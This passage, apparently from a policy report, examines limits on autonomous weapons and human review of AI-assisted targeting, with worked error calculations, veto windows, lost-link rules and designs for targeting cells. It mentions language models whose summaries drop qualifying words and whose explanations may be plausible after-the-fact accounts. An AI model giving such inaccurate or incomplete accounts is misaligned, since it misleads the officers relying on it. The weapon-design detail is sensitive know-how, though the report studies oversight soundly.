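Finally, a weapon that can change its own mission can undo the other five limits. The ICRC is particularly concerned about machine learning that continues after activation, because the weapon may then use force in circumstances its user did not foresee. It adds that swarms can behave in ways that nobody designed into the individual drones. The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS would stop a weapon from "significantly" modifying its mission parameters without human intervention, but states could still disagree about smaller changes. According to the United Nations transcript of the last session, Türkiye told the group that it reads the clause as allowing autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within parameters a human has already authorised. However, a new route can take a weapon over streets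 that the planner never examined. Self-protection might mean turning away from a missile, or it might mean firing at the launcher, which would add a target to the list.

### A worked example with vehicles

A calculation with invented numbers shows how some of these limits work together. Suppose a drone carrying several small missiles searches 25 km² for military lorries. Each square kilometre contains on average 0.4 civilian vehicles that resemble the target, and the drone mistakes 5% of these for targets.

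expected false engagements = area × similar vehicles per km² × false-match rate

= 25 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.5

If the commander cuts the area to 5 km², the result is 0.1. The chance of at least one false engagement is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, where n is the number of similar vehicles. The table also gives the effect of a cap of one engagement when the area contains no real target.

| | 25 km² | 5 km² |
|---|---|---|
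| Similar civilian vehicles | 10 | 2 |
| Expected false engagements without a cap | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Chance of at least one | 40% | 10% |
| Chance of two or more without a cap | 9% | 0.3% |
| Expected false engagements with a cap of one | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The calculation assumes that no vehicles enter or leave the area, and that the drone examines each vehicle once, attacks everything it identifies as a target, and makes each mistake independently of the others. All of these assumptions are doubtful. If the drone sweeps the area three times and each look carries a separate 5% risk of error, it will mistake about 14% of the vehicles for targets at some point, and the expected number of false engagements in the larger area rises to 1.4. If instead two similar vehicles enter the larger area every hour and the drone examines every vehicle once, the expected number is 1.1 for a six-hour search and 0.6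 for a one-hour search.

The cap seems to achieve little in the table because it cannot prevent the first mistake. It is much more useful when the 5% is too low. Suppose the drone has never encountered a local model of delivery van and mistakes half of the ten vehicles for military lorries. It would attack five civilian vehicles on average without a cap, but one with a cap. A cap also helps somewhat when a real target is present. With one military lorry among the ten civilian vehicles, a drone that always recognises the lorry and examines the vehicles in random order has a 22% chance of attacking a civilian vehicle first, after which the cap stops it.

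Reducing the area also reduces the chance of finding the lorry. If the lorry is equally likely to be anywhere in the 25 km², a search of 5 km² has a one in five chance of finding it. The commander would then expect 0.1 false engagements for 0.2 lorries found, the same ratio as before. A smaller area improves the ratio only if the commander has intelligence about which part to search.

The law sets no acceptable number of false engagements. The ICRC considers an attack indiscriminate if the user activates a weapon against military vehicles when they could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger strikes. A 40% chance of such a strike would surely make the attack indiscriminate, and a 10% chance probably would too. The commander would have to reduce the risk further, for example by waiting until the road is closed to civilian traffic, or have a person approve each attack.

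### Manual, semi-automatic and automatic modes

Air-defence systems let people change how much approval the machine needs. The names and details vary, but most offer modes like the following.

| Mode | What the system does | What a person does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Detects and tracks objects | Identifies the object, chooses a weapon and fires | No shot |
| Semi-automatic | Also classifies the threat and prepares the engagement | Approves each engagement | No shot |
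| Automatic | Also fires at whatever meets the preset criteria | Supervises, and can order the system to hold fire | The system fires |

The important step is from semi-automatic to automatic mode. Hawley, the psychologist who studied the Patriot shootdowns, wrote in a 2017 CNAS paper that Patriot's semi-automatic mode was only slightly more automated than the older Hawk missile system and still kept the operator in the loop. He called the automatic mode a significant jump in capability.

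Automatic modes are neither new nor rare. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists the Phalanx gun, Aegis, Patriot and the Harpy class of loitering munitions as systems that can, under defined conditions, select and engage targets without a human pulling the trigger for each shot. A loitering munition circles over an area until its sensor finds a matching target, then dives into it. Sari reports that more than twenty other states have adopted the US Navy's Phalanx.

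The Phalanx defends the last kilometre or two around a ship, while Patriot reaches tens of kilometres. Switching a Phalanx to automatic puts a small volume of air at risk for as long as the threat lasts, and Defense One (2025) notes that there is little danger to bystanders around a Navy ship in open water. A Patriot battery in automatic mode covers airspace that friendly aircraft and perhaps airliners are using. Its operators also usually have more time than a Phalanx crew, so there is less reason to give up human approval before firing.

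An operator normally changes the mode at a console, but the ship's captain or the battery's commander has the authority to order the change, within standing orders from headquarters. The commander can often order only a partial change. On Aegis ships, as Scharre describes in *Army of None*, the crew prepare rules for which tracks the system may engage, based on features such as speed, altitude and direction, and the captain decides when to activate them. A separate key-operated switch blocks the missiles from firing, whatever the mode.

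Crews can forget which mode a weapon is in. The Patriot battery that killed a US Navy pilot in 2003 was apparently still in automatic mode when its crew brought the launchers to ready. Crews have a strong reason to switch to automatic when an attack begins, but less reason to switch back afterward. Designers could make the system return to semi-automatic after a set time unless someone renews the order, but this would be dangerous if it happened during a second attack.

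### Veto windows and stop buttons

A veto window is the time a person has to cancel an engagement before the system fires. It protects people only if the operator can notice the warning, check the target and respond in that time. Suppose the window lasts 30 seconds, as it did in Cummings and Mitchell's drone simulation, and the operator needs 5 seconds to notice a warning, 20 to check the target and 2 to press the button. The operator can handle one warning in 27 seconds. If two arrive together and the operator notices both at once, handling them takes 49 seconds, so the system fires at the second target before the operator has finished checking it.

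An operator dealing with one countdown may miss the chance to veto a second attack. When the target is not urgent, designers can prevent this by having the system hold the second countdown until the operator has finished with the first, or treat silence as a refusal. Neither option is safe against an incoming missile. There is too little time for a person to make the judgement after the system is activated, so it has to be made beforehand.

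A longer countdown also won't help an operator who cannot see that anything is wrong. Suppose the software mistakes a minibus for a military lorry and marks it on the map with a lorry symbol. The operator sees a lorry inside the permitted area at the permitted time and lets the attack proceed. The stop button works, but nothing on the screen gives the operator a reason to press it. A stop command can prevent a mistaken attack only if the error is visible, the operator recognises it in time, and the command reaches the weapon while the attack can still be stopped.

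share of false engagements prevented = share visible × share recognised in time × share of commands that arrive in time

In an illustrative case, half the errors are visible to operators, who recognise 60% of those in time, and 90% of the stop commands arrive in time. The stop button then prevents 27% of false engagements. A perfect radio link would raise this to 30%. With the original link, making 90% of the errors visible would raise it to 49%. Armed forces might therefore gain more from showing the operator a live picture beside the software's label than from a faster link, although the picture also needs a good link.

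Some errors become visible only when the weapon hits. The crew can then use the stop button to protect the next target, but if they have launched many weapons at once, they may have no time to recall the others. With a single loitering munition there is no next target, so a stop button doesn't help if the error becomes visible only at impact.

The ICRC reports that human operators supervise almost all existing autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene. It also reports that users of close-in guns and similar protection systems for vehicles can cancel or suspend an attack. This is reassuring for the weapons now in common use, most of which work close to their crews. A crew would find it much harder to supervise loitering munitions a hundred kilometres away through enemy jamming.

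### Deactivation and lost links

A stop command needs a working radio link, which jamming can cut. The designer has to decide in advance what the weapon does if it loses the link. It can return to its base, circle and wait, carry on with its mission, or disable itself.

If a weapon loses contact with its operator while it is still looking for targets, letting it continue is the most dangerous choice for civilians, because nobody can correct it. Making it abort is the safest choice, but it lets an enemy defeat every such weapon with a jammer. Jamming is one of the main reasons both sides in Ukraine are making their drones more autonomous. A compromise is to let the weapon finish an attack on a target that a person has already selected but not choose a new one. The 2012 version of the US directive required this of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. It works well against a parked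 launcher, but a weapon following a vehicle through traffic may lose it behind a building and then pick up a different one.

The 1907 Hague Convention on naval mines required some weapons to have built-in limits because nobody could recall them after release. It forbids laying unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them ceases to control them. It also requires torpedoes to become harmless if they miss.

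Modern treaties distinguish several ways to put a weapon permanently out of action. A self-destruction mechanism blows it up. In self-neutralisation, an automatic device makes it inoperable, and in self-deactivation, an essential component such as a battery runs out permanently. The last two leave explosive on the ground, which is dangerous for anyone who picks it up. But a drone that destroys itself over a town drops fragments on the people below, so the commander also needs to set where it may self-destruct.

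Self-destruction and self-deactivation mechanisms can fail. Under the amended mines protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), up to 10% of the anti-personnel mines that forces scatter from a distance may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Self-deactivation serves as a backup, and no more than one in a thousand may still work as a mine after 120 days. The Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions from its ban if each submunition weighs more than four kilograms, is designed to detect and engage a single target, and has electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation.

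These treaties show that governments can agree on measurable technical limits. The Geneva draft of December 2025 is vaguer. Under it, states should ensure that people can deactivate an autonomous weapon in a timely manner "and/or" that the weapon has a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation. A drone with no radio, like the ones Ukrainian officials recovered, could therefore meet the clause by destroying itself when its battery runs low, even though nobody could stop it during the hours before that.

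### Whether a person should approve every attack

The case for human approval of every attack is that it puts the judgement as close as possible to the moment when someone may die. An officer looking at the target just before an attack can notice children beside a lorry, or a white cloth in a window, that the planner could not have known about that morning. Approval also makes a particular person responsible for each attack. Panama's delegate told the Geneva meeting that human control is necessary to establish who would be legally responsible if an autonomous weapon caused a violation. Bangladesh's delegate warned against letting human involvement become remote or procedural.

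Requiring officers to approve each target also slows a force down. Ten officers who spend ten minutes on each target can approve 60 attacks an hour, while a thousand autonomous drones could make a thousand. People who fear war on that scale see the slower pace as an advantage, but commanders facing such an attack would see it as a serious weakness.

Even if a person must approve every attack, an officer who spends 20 seconds on each name on the target list may not be judging any of them. Requiring approval for everything would also rule out the automatic mode of a ship's gun when a person would be too slow to save the crew.

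The ICRC, one of the main critics of autonomous weapons, does not insist on direct control of the weapon itself. Stop Killer Robots, another main critic, urges states to reject the automation of killing and keep "meaningful human control". According to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the campaign wants to prohibit weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. A supervised gun that shoots down missiles could probably stay in service under both groups' proposals.

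### Bans on targeting people

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on any autonomous weapon that "one or more persons" would trigger by their presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile otherwise represents people. Because the ban depends on what triggers the weapon, it would cover a drone that recognises the shape of a soldier but not a missile that recognises tanks, even though the missile kills the crew.

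The legal argument for the ban is that a person's status depends on things a sensor can hardly measure. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. If the civilian intends to help the enemy, the theft counts as taking part in the fighting, and attackers may target the civilian while it lasts. A civilian who steals for personal gain stays protected, even though the two thefts could look identical.

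Soldiers can also become protected from attack within seconds, when they surrender or a wound leaves them unable to fight. In sensor data, a soldier laying down a rifle and raising both hands may look much like one about to shoulder it and shoot. Gestures are ambiguous even between people. The ICRC notes that France and Belgium treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a wish to negotiate. Human operators do sometimes understand such gestures. In May 2023, a Russian soldier near Bakhmut signalled to a Ukrainian drone that he wanted to surrender, and its pilots guided him to Ukrainian lines.

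The limits that work for missiles and radars are not enough for anti-personnel drones. A commander could prevent most attacks on civilians by sending the drones only into a strip of the front that all civilians have left, but wounded and surrendering soldiers would still be there. The ICRC warns that forces using such drones in swarms might leave no survivors and so breach the rule against denying quarter.

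Other arguments against these weapons do not depend on how well the sensors work. In August 2026 the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president called the autonomous targeting of humans by machines a "moral red line", as Al-Monitor (2026) reported. Someone who holds this view would object even to a drone that recognised surrender perfectly. The ICRC also expects that police or armed groups could acquire anti-personnel weapons, or modify and misuse them. This fear is reasonable for small, cheap drones, though a ban on states would do less to stop a group that builds its own from commercial parts.

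### The case for bounded autonomy

Many military lawyers and officers think the debate wrongly concentrates on the period after an autonomous weapon is activated. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College, argues that US policy should define appropriate human judgement throughout the engagement process and must not fixate on what an operator can do after activation. Canada's delegate in Geneva likewise said that people can exercise control directly or indirectly, before or during an attack, depending on the circumstances.

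This argument is good when circumstances don't change between the judgement and the strike. A commander who has examined an empty stretch of sea and set the weapon to attack only missiles for one hour may have judged more carefully than an officer who approves targets one after another. The argument is weaker when the engineers rely on the commander to choose a safe area, the commander relies on the engineers' target profile, and nobody considers what happens if a bus matches that profile.

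Supporters also argue that a bounded weapon can be more accurate than people. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) describes how fatigue, distress and overload slow remote drone pilots' reactions and lead to errors, although it also raises ethical objections to handing their work to machines. In the example with ten civilian vehicles, a tired crew that misidentified 8% of them would cause 0.8 false engagements on average, compared with the drone's 0.5, so requiring that crew's approval in place of the drone's own selection would make the result worse.

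The comparison depends on the 5% figure, which a developer would normally measure in tests. The ICRC argues that autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in war, where enemies hack, spoof and deceive them and other systems interfere in unforeseen ways. Drones with the same software are also likely to repeat each other's mistakes, whereas the officer on the next shift may correctly identify a van that a tired colleague mistook for a lorry. The crew can refuse an attack for reasons outside the target profile. A fair comparison would therefore count strikes on correctly identified lorries with civilians beside them, as well as mistaken identifications.

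The best alternative to an autonomous drone may sometimes be an artillery barrage across the same field, rather than a careful officer with a clear picture of the situation. Artillery shells cannot recognise anything, so a drone with a low false-match rate could well kill fewer civilians if its other limits hold. But international humanitarian law also requires the attacker to consider other feasible methods, including a drone whose pilot can see the target area.

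Military vehicles on roads with civilian traffic are the hardest case. A drone with a camera often has minutes to spare, so the time pressure that missile crews face doesn't justify skipping human approval. Jamming is a stronger reason, because it can cut the link between the drone and its operator. A commander could require approval while the link works and forbid the drone to choose new targets when the link fails, accepting that some enemy vehicles will escape as a result.

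## Organising review in targeting and command systems

When people approve each attack, as they do for most strikes planned at a headquarters, they divide the checking. Analysts, a lawyer and specialists in weapons and civilian harm all work on a target nomination before the commander sees it. Each could catch a mistake, but each also tends to accept the previous person's work, so an early error can pass through the whole targeting cell.

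### One nomination, from database to strike

Suppose an AI program identifies a warehouse on the edge of a town as an ammunition store and nominates it as a target. Military lorries have stopped there on four nights, and a database entry lists the owner as an army supplier. The steps below add the AI recommendation to the process in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a manual for US targeting staffs.

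An electronic target folder holds the intelligence, planning and legal information about one potential target, such as a warehouse. The folder must contain a minimum set of data before the warehouse can join the list of candidate targets, but a complete folder can still be wrong. To check the identification, an analyst has to look at the original images and reports and find out who else uses the building.

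The commander can ask the intelligence agencies to vet a site if staff could easily mistake its function or if civilians may use it too. The agencies' doubts do not bind the commander. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against vetting every target, because this would overstretch the agencies and leave less attention for the riskiest cases.

A validation board or a similar group then decides whether the warehouse fits the commander's objectives, the law of war and the rules of engagement. The lawyer who advises on this needs to know how recent the evidence of military use is, because a building that troops have left may no longer be a lawful target. British forces also have a policy adviser who, according to War on the Rocks, considers whether the forces should strike a target, while the lawyer considers whether they lawfully could. For example, the warehouse might be a lawful target but belong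 to a family whose help the force needs.

Other specialists estimate the harm to civilians. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), certified analysts have five levels of analysis, from an initial assessment to an estimate of casualties. Commands now use a later, classified edition, according to Defense Daily. In the 2015 edition, the Joint Chiefs reworded one of the method's basic questions to reflect that identifying the target is not primarily the estimator's job. If a warehouse has been identified as an ammunition store, the estimator works out what the blast would do to people nearby but largely accepts the identification. The estimate may therefore leave out aid workers who are sorting clothes inside.

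The commander usually decides on a whole list of targets and can approve, reject or change it. The Joint Chiefs warn that removing a seemingly isolated target can make an entire list ineffective, so rejecting one target may be awkward. Shortly before the attack, the crew or their controllers confirm the target's identification again, and they keep watching for changes until the weapon strikes.

*Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 research seminar, lists four things that people overseeing AI need: knowledge of the situation, the power to affect it, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The table applies the first two to each step of the warehouse's path.

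| Step | What the person must see | What the person must be able to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Source data | Where each item came from, its date, and any corrections in other systems | To enter an item as current without confirmation |
| AI recommendation | The items that produced the score | To pass on a nomination that nobody can trace to evidence |
| Analyst's check | Original images and reports, including those that point to civilian use | The identification |
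| Legal advice | Evidence of military use, remaining doubts and expected harm | To advise that the attack would be lawful |
| Harm estimate | Who is in and around the building at the planned hour | To give an estimate based on outdated population data |
| Commander's approval | The case for and against, with unresolved objections | The target, the weapon or the time |
| Last check | The building as it is now, and what the approvers assumed about it | To release the weapon |

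In the US system the lawyer and the estimator advise the commander, who can overrule them, so their objections matter only if the commander hears them. The crew makes the last check and also depends on information from earlier steps. A crew that sees people carrying boxes will recognise a problem only if it knows the approvers expected an empty building.

One aircraft may find, identify and attack a mobile target with a much shorter approval process that involves fewer people. The Joint Chiefs want commanders to make as many decisions as possible in advance and explain how much risk they will accept. This saves time, but advance guidance can cover only situations that somebody thought of.

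### Limiting and sorting nominations

US doctrine deals with overlong target lists by having planners draw a cut line on the draft list. They expect to have enough aircraft, munitions and other resources to engage the targets above the line. A commander could also draw a second line, which is not in current doctrine, at the number of nominations the reviewers can examine properly, and leave the rest for the next day. At present the Joint Chiefs deal with the agencies' limited capacity by vetting only some targets, which protects the agencies' time but does not slow the nominations.

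Under a cap on nominations, some real targets wait, and a few will move before anybody reviews them. A cap can also distort the choice of targets. If the staff meet it by keeping only the nominations with the highest scores, they may get many well-documented depots and miss the launcher that matters most. To avoid this, the commander would have to rank nominations by military importance as well as by the software's confidence.

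Sorting targets by risk lets reviewers spend more time on the riskier ones. Reviewing 1,000 nominations a day at ten minutes each takes about 167 staff hours. In the same hours, reviewers could give 200 risky cases thirty minutes each and the other 800 five minutes each. Published doctrine supports such sorting. Besides optional vetting, US forces keep a no-strike list of protected places such as schools and hospitals, and refer a target to the defence secretary or the president if the expected civilian harm exceeds the criteria for sensitive targets.

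Commanders can change who decides on risky cases. In the campaign against the Islamic State, the head of US Central Command originally had to decide how much risk to accept in any strike that could kill civilians. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Changing the Rules of Engagement* reports that the coalition later let the commander of the task force or his deputy decide. These officers probably knew the local situation better and could answer sooner, but the change removed a review by someone less absorbed in the daily fighting.

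A similar dispute concerns the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs higher-level approval. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told Defense Daily that without such a number there is no "forcing mechanism" for a conversation about acceptable harm. The defence department maintained that its estimates are rigorous and that it regularly updates its method. Rigorous estimates would not answer her point, because they do not oblige anyone to discuss the expected harm. But a cut-off does depend on accurate estimates. If a staff's estimates were consistently half the true figure, a cut-off of ten would allow strikes that kill twenty to proceed without that approval. Defense Daily quotes an argument for recalibrating the process wherever it systematically underestimates casualties.

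Cases can also be sorted by whether the decision can be reversed. A commander who sends a surveillance drone to the wrong street can redirect it, so a reviewer could check a sample of such decisions afterwards. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a guide from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) mainly about civilian systems, recommends sampling more heavily when the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. It also warns that a harmful decision may already have taken effect before anyone reviews it. Sampling therefore cannot be the only check on lethal strikes.

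People seem to dislike checking everything at speed. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI's marking of 82 exam answers in 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline answers or on the kinds of mistake the AI was likely to make. The workshops were meant to gather ideas for better displays, so this is evidence only about how the work felt. Exam marking also differs from targeting in that a university can correct a mark after a complaint.

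The main danger in sorting is that the label that determines the risk tier may be wrong. A school that the database lists as a barracks would get the five-minute review given to ordinary military sites. The staff should therefore also sort by features that don't depend on the label, such as the age of the latest confirmation or the distance to houses.

### What the reviewer sees, and in what order

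Experiments suggest that people defer less to software if they form a judgement before they see its answer. The EDPS suggests that reviewers record their own judgement first when a task is not urgent, and notes that some radiologists work this way. This is harder in targeting, because the nomination that an analyst reviews is the software's answer. An analyst who opens a folder called "ammunition store" already knows how the program classified the target.

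A cell could avoid this by giving the analyst an unlabelled image and asking what the building is for and who uses it. The analyst would also need to see some sites that the software had not nominated, or "military" would always be the safe guess. One extra site for every four nominations would add 25% to this part of the work.

Multiple sources help only if they are independent. Three reports about a warehouse may all come from one intercepted phone call, in which case they count as one source. US doctrine lists several ways to identify a target, including visual recognition and electronic signals, and a headquarters could require two that draw on different sources. Israel reportedly relaxed a similar rule at the start of the war in Gaza. Requiring a second source takes sensor time that other units also want. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, requests for intelligence collection have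 generally outpaced the assets available.

The EDPS also recommends showing confidence scores. A score of 92% is useful if about 92 of every 100 nominations with that score are correct, but few targeting staffs could check this, because they often never learn who was in the building. A single number also doesn't show the reason for doubt. A display could help the officer more if it showed that someone last confirmed the building's use seven years ago and that a drone filmed lorries there last night.

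The display should also show the age of the item on which the identification depends. If it shows only the date of the newest item, a report of lorries from last night can make the whole target folder look up to date. The Joint Chiefs' doctrine partly covers this problem by calling for intelligence agencies to have another chance to raise concerns before the decision, especially if considerable time has passed since validation. Showing the age of every item would take more work, because somebody would have to record when each fact was last known to be true rather than when the file was last saved. It could also clutter the screen, so designers would have to choose a few facts to put first.

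### Shifts, pauses and records

Other professions limit how long people may concentrate. British rules have long required air traffic controllers to take a half-hour break after at most two hours on duty. If a targeting cell adopted the same limit, each reviewer would be available for 80% of a shift, so keeping ten at work would take 13 people per shift, or 39 over three shifts. The extra staff would be in addition to the spare capacity that keeps a queue short, because quiet spells may not come when reviewers need a rest. This limit is a proposal for targeting staffs, and the best session length would need testing. A reviewer who leaves halfway through a case also has to hand it over, which can introduce mistakes.

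Analysts should have the authority to pause the queue as well as individual targets. If an analyst finds that the software has mistaken a type of delivery van for a military vehicle, the next fifty nominations may contain the same error. The analyst should be able to stop all nominations of that type until someone finds the cause. Policy Options (2025) proposes that Canada require humans to decide on potentially lethal actions, with enough time and information to halt them. But pausing means leaving some real targets alone for hours, and an enemy who learned what triggers a pause might try to provoke one.

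People may have this authority and still not use it. The EDPS describes an algorithm that Polish job centres used between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into three categories of support. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia, performance targets for the number of debt notices led welfare staff to approve automated notices without proper review. A commander who ranks analysts by how many nominations they clear should expect similar lapses in review. It would be safer to let analysts pause the queue without asking permission, and to have someone who is not responsible for output decide when to restart it.

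Under US doctrine, the unit that nominates a target already supplies the reasoning that links the target to the desired effect, and planners further down can read it. That reasoning explains why hitting the warehouse would help the campaign, but not necessarily why somebody thought it was free of civilians. A better record would also contain the strongest evidence against the identification and the reviewer's reason for rejecting that evidence. If writing this took two minutes per nomination, 1,000 nominations a day would require another 33 hours of work, adding a fifth to the time taken by the ten-minute reviews.

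The software should record what it showed and which version produced it. Policy Options recommends that suppliers be required to give independent reviewers event logs, model versions and explanations when things go wrong, and that Canada not deploy a system whose supplier can't do this. An officer's stated reason for a decision is useful evidence only if the officer wrote it. If a language model drafts the reason and the officer clicks to accept it, the record will prove little more than a signature would, even though it looks better.

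### Why a second reviewer may add little

A common response to missed errors is to add a second reviewer. If each reviewer misses 30% of wrong nominations and their mistakes are independent, only 9% (30% × 30%) of wrong nominations get past both. But if the mistakes come from errors in data that both rely on, the second reviewer will miss nearly everything the first one missed, and the figure may stay close to 30%.

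Most real cases are probably somewhere in between. Imagine 100 wrong nominations, of which 20 are impossible to detect from the folder because, for example, the only image predates the school. Each reviewer misses these 20 and also 10 of the other 80, or one in eight. Two reviewers working separately would both miss one in 64 of the detectable errors, which is about one nomination. Together they would miss about 21 of the 100. In general, if *m* is the share that each reviewer misses and *h* is the share that nobody can detect from the common data:

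share missed by two reviewers = h + (m − h)² ÷ (1 − h)

| Errors nobody can detect from the folder | Missed by one reviewer | Missed by two | Missed by three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 9% | 3% |
| 10% | 30% | 14% | 11% |
| 20% | 30% | 21% | 20% |
| 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

A third reviewer helps very little when a fifth of the errors are undetectable. New evidence would help more. In the example with 20 undetectable errors out of 100, a recent satellite image might make 15 of them detectable. One reviewer who still missed one in eight of the detectable errors would then miss about 17 in total, which is fewer than two reviewers would miss with the old folder. Whether this takes fewer resources than adding reviewers depends on whether a satellite or drone is available.

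These figures also hold only if the reviewers don't influence each other. The EDPS distinguishes two forms of the "four-eyes principle", in which a second person checks an important decision. In the sequential form, the second reviewer sees the first one's decision and can question the reasoning, but may defer to it. In the parallel form, both judge without knowing the other's answer, which encourages independent thinking. In the flight experiments, two-person crews made as many automation errors as individuals, which is a reason to prefer having reviewers work separately and from separate evidence.

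A second review of every case doubles the labour and, if either reviewer can veto, rejects more correct nominations. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of 900 correct nominations, one reviewer loses 45 targets and two independent reviewers lose about 88. A commander may accept the extra work and lost targets for strikes near homes but not for strikes on isolated radars. The second reviewer is most useful where the first is likely to be tired or careless, because a fresh person can catch visible errors that the first missed.

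### A second AI as a checker

An AI checker could read a 400-page folder in seconds, without additional review staff. If it were set up to make the case against each nomination, as an article in War on the Rocks proposes, it could look for the warehouse's other tenants, compare the address with the no-strike list and flag that nobody has looked inside since the previous year. A busy analyst might well skip some of these checks. The article also points out that commanders have every incentive to want such a check, since their careers and perhaps their liberty are at risk.

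The difficulty is again that errors may not be independent. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote software for the same task, deciding whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Across a million test cases, the programs failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Some inputs were hard enough that different programmers got them wrong without copying from one another.

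Language models may have more in common than those programs did, because their developers train them on much of the same text. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. These were not military tasks, so the figure can't be used directly in a calculation about targets, but it is still a good reason not to multiply two models' error rates as if their errors were independent. Using two copies of one model would be worse, because an enemy decoy that fools the first might also fool the second.

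A checker could also make people less careful. Suppose a reviewer alone misses 30% of errors, an AI checker catches 40%, and their mistakes are independent. Together they miss 18% if the reviewer works as carefully as before. If the reviewer relies on the checker and starts to miss 50%, together they miss 30%, the same as the reviewer alone did before. Analysts might also soon stop reading the checker's alarms if most are false. With 100 wrong and 900 correct nominations a day, a checker that flagged 40% of the wrong ones and 10% of the correct ones would raise 130 alarms, 90 of them false.

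The safest AI reviewer is probably one that can raise objections but can't approve anything. Its mistakes would then cause delays and some lost targets, but it could not by itself make a weak case look strong. It should give the analyst the document behind each objection, so that checking the objection takes a minute rather than an hour. Some checks need no AI at all. A simple rule that stops any nomination whose last confirmation is more than 90 days old will fail in different ways from a language model, and anyone can see how it works, though it still needs correct dates.

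War on the Rocks argues that better oversight will almost certainly require governments to trust the technology more than they do now. This may be right for searching documents and comparing lists, because staff can check the results. Governments have much less reason to trust a model's judgment of whether civilian harm would be excessive, because staff have no agreed answers to compare it with.

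### Summaries and plans that leave things out

Many officers will first use AI as a writing tool. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) say the US defence department is rapidly extending AI to its forces, including through GenAI.MIL, its generative AI platform. At the most basic level, these systems aggregate data and detect patterns. A summary of forty intelligence reports may determine what a person knows when they recommend an attack, even though the summary itself doesn't recommend one.

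Omissions from a summary are harder for a reviewer to catch than false sentences, because there is no sentence to compare with its source. One of forty reports on a warehouse might say that an aid agency rented it last month. A summary that mentions only regular military traffic could still be accurate in every word. A reviewer who opens five reports at random has a one in eight chance of finding the one about the aid agency, and opening twenty raises that chance only to one in two. Searching all forty for signs of civilian use is quicker and more likely to succeed, but the reviewer has to think of doing it.

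Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models made broader claims than the originals, even when prompted to be accurate, and in a direct comparison their summaries were far more likely to overgeneralise than human-written ones. The summaries often left out words that limited a finding to a particular group or condition. In an intelligence report, words such as "until March" or "according to one source" limit claims in the same way. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

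Summaries written by people also leave things out. Under US doctrine, staff condense the long folder on each target into a short brief, and the commander rarely reads more. The person who wrote the brief can explain what it left out and why. A language model will also give an explanation, but it may be a plausible account written afterwards. Because the software is fast, staff may also use it to summarise material they would once have read, which can introduce omissions where there were none.

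A headquarters could require every generated summary to include a section on contrary evidence and a list of the documents the model had but did not use. It could also commission a second summary that makes the strongest case that the target is in civilian use. Before reading either summary, the analyst could write down what would rule the target out and then search for it in the original documents. These steps use up some of the time the summary saved. Marking the text as AI-generated takes almost no effort, and the false report about a Chinese ship is a reason to keep the mark when someone reformats or forwards the text.

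Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor?* warns that decision-support tools can narrow the options a commander perceives and give priority to certain targets. War on the Rocks calls this the "triage trap". If a model drafts three plans for destroying a bridge, the staff may compare them carefully and never consider blocking the road or waiting a day. One remedy is for the staff to write at least one plan of their own before they read the model's, and to include not attacking among the options.

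Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* is more hopeful, suggesting that people could spend more time on strategic choices and compliance with international humanitarian law if AI handles the technical detail. Review would benefit only if commanders let reviewers keep the saved time, and they could just as easily use it to produce more plans. The EDPS suggests a cautious default. When people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were making the decisions and oversee it accordingly.

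### Nuclear warning and command

Leaders who receive a nuclear warning cannot limit the number of nominations or postpone the review. They may also have less time than Soviet leaders would have had in 1983, because a missile from a submarine near the coast can arrive in much less than half an hour. But the questions about sources, second reviewers and reversibility still apply.

On 9 November 1979, test data simulating a Soviet attack got into the live US warning system, and screens at several command centres showed the same large attack. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations directly, whose data showed no missiles. Having more officers watch the screens would not have helped, because all the screens depended on the same faulty input.

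US warning practice is to seek confirmation from two kinds of sensor, satellites that detect the heat of a launch and radars that detect the missile in flight. An example with invented numbers illustrates the value of independent confirmation. Suppose that in a thousand years there is one real attack, which every sensor detects, and one false alarm every ten years. Only one of the 101 alarms would be real. If an independent second system confirms just one false alarm in a thousand, an alarm that both systems report is about 91% likely to be real. If both systems take their data from the same faulty computer, the second confirms every false alarm, and the chance remains about 1%.

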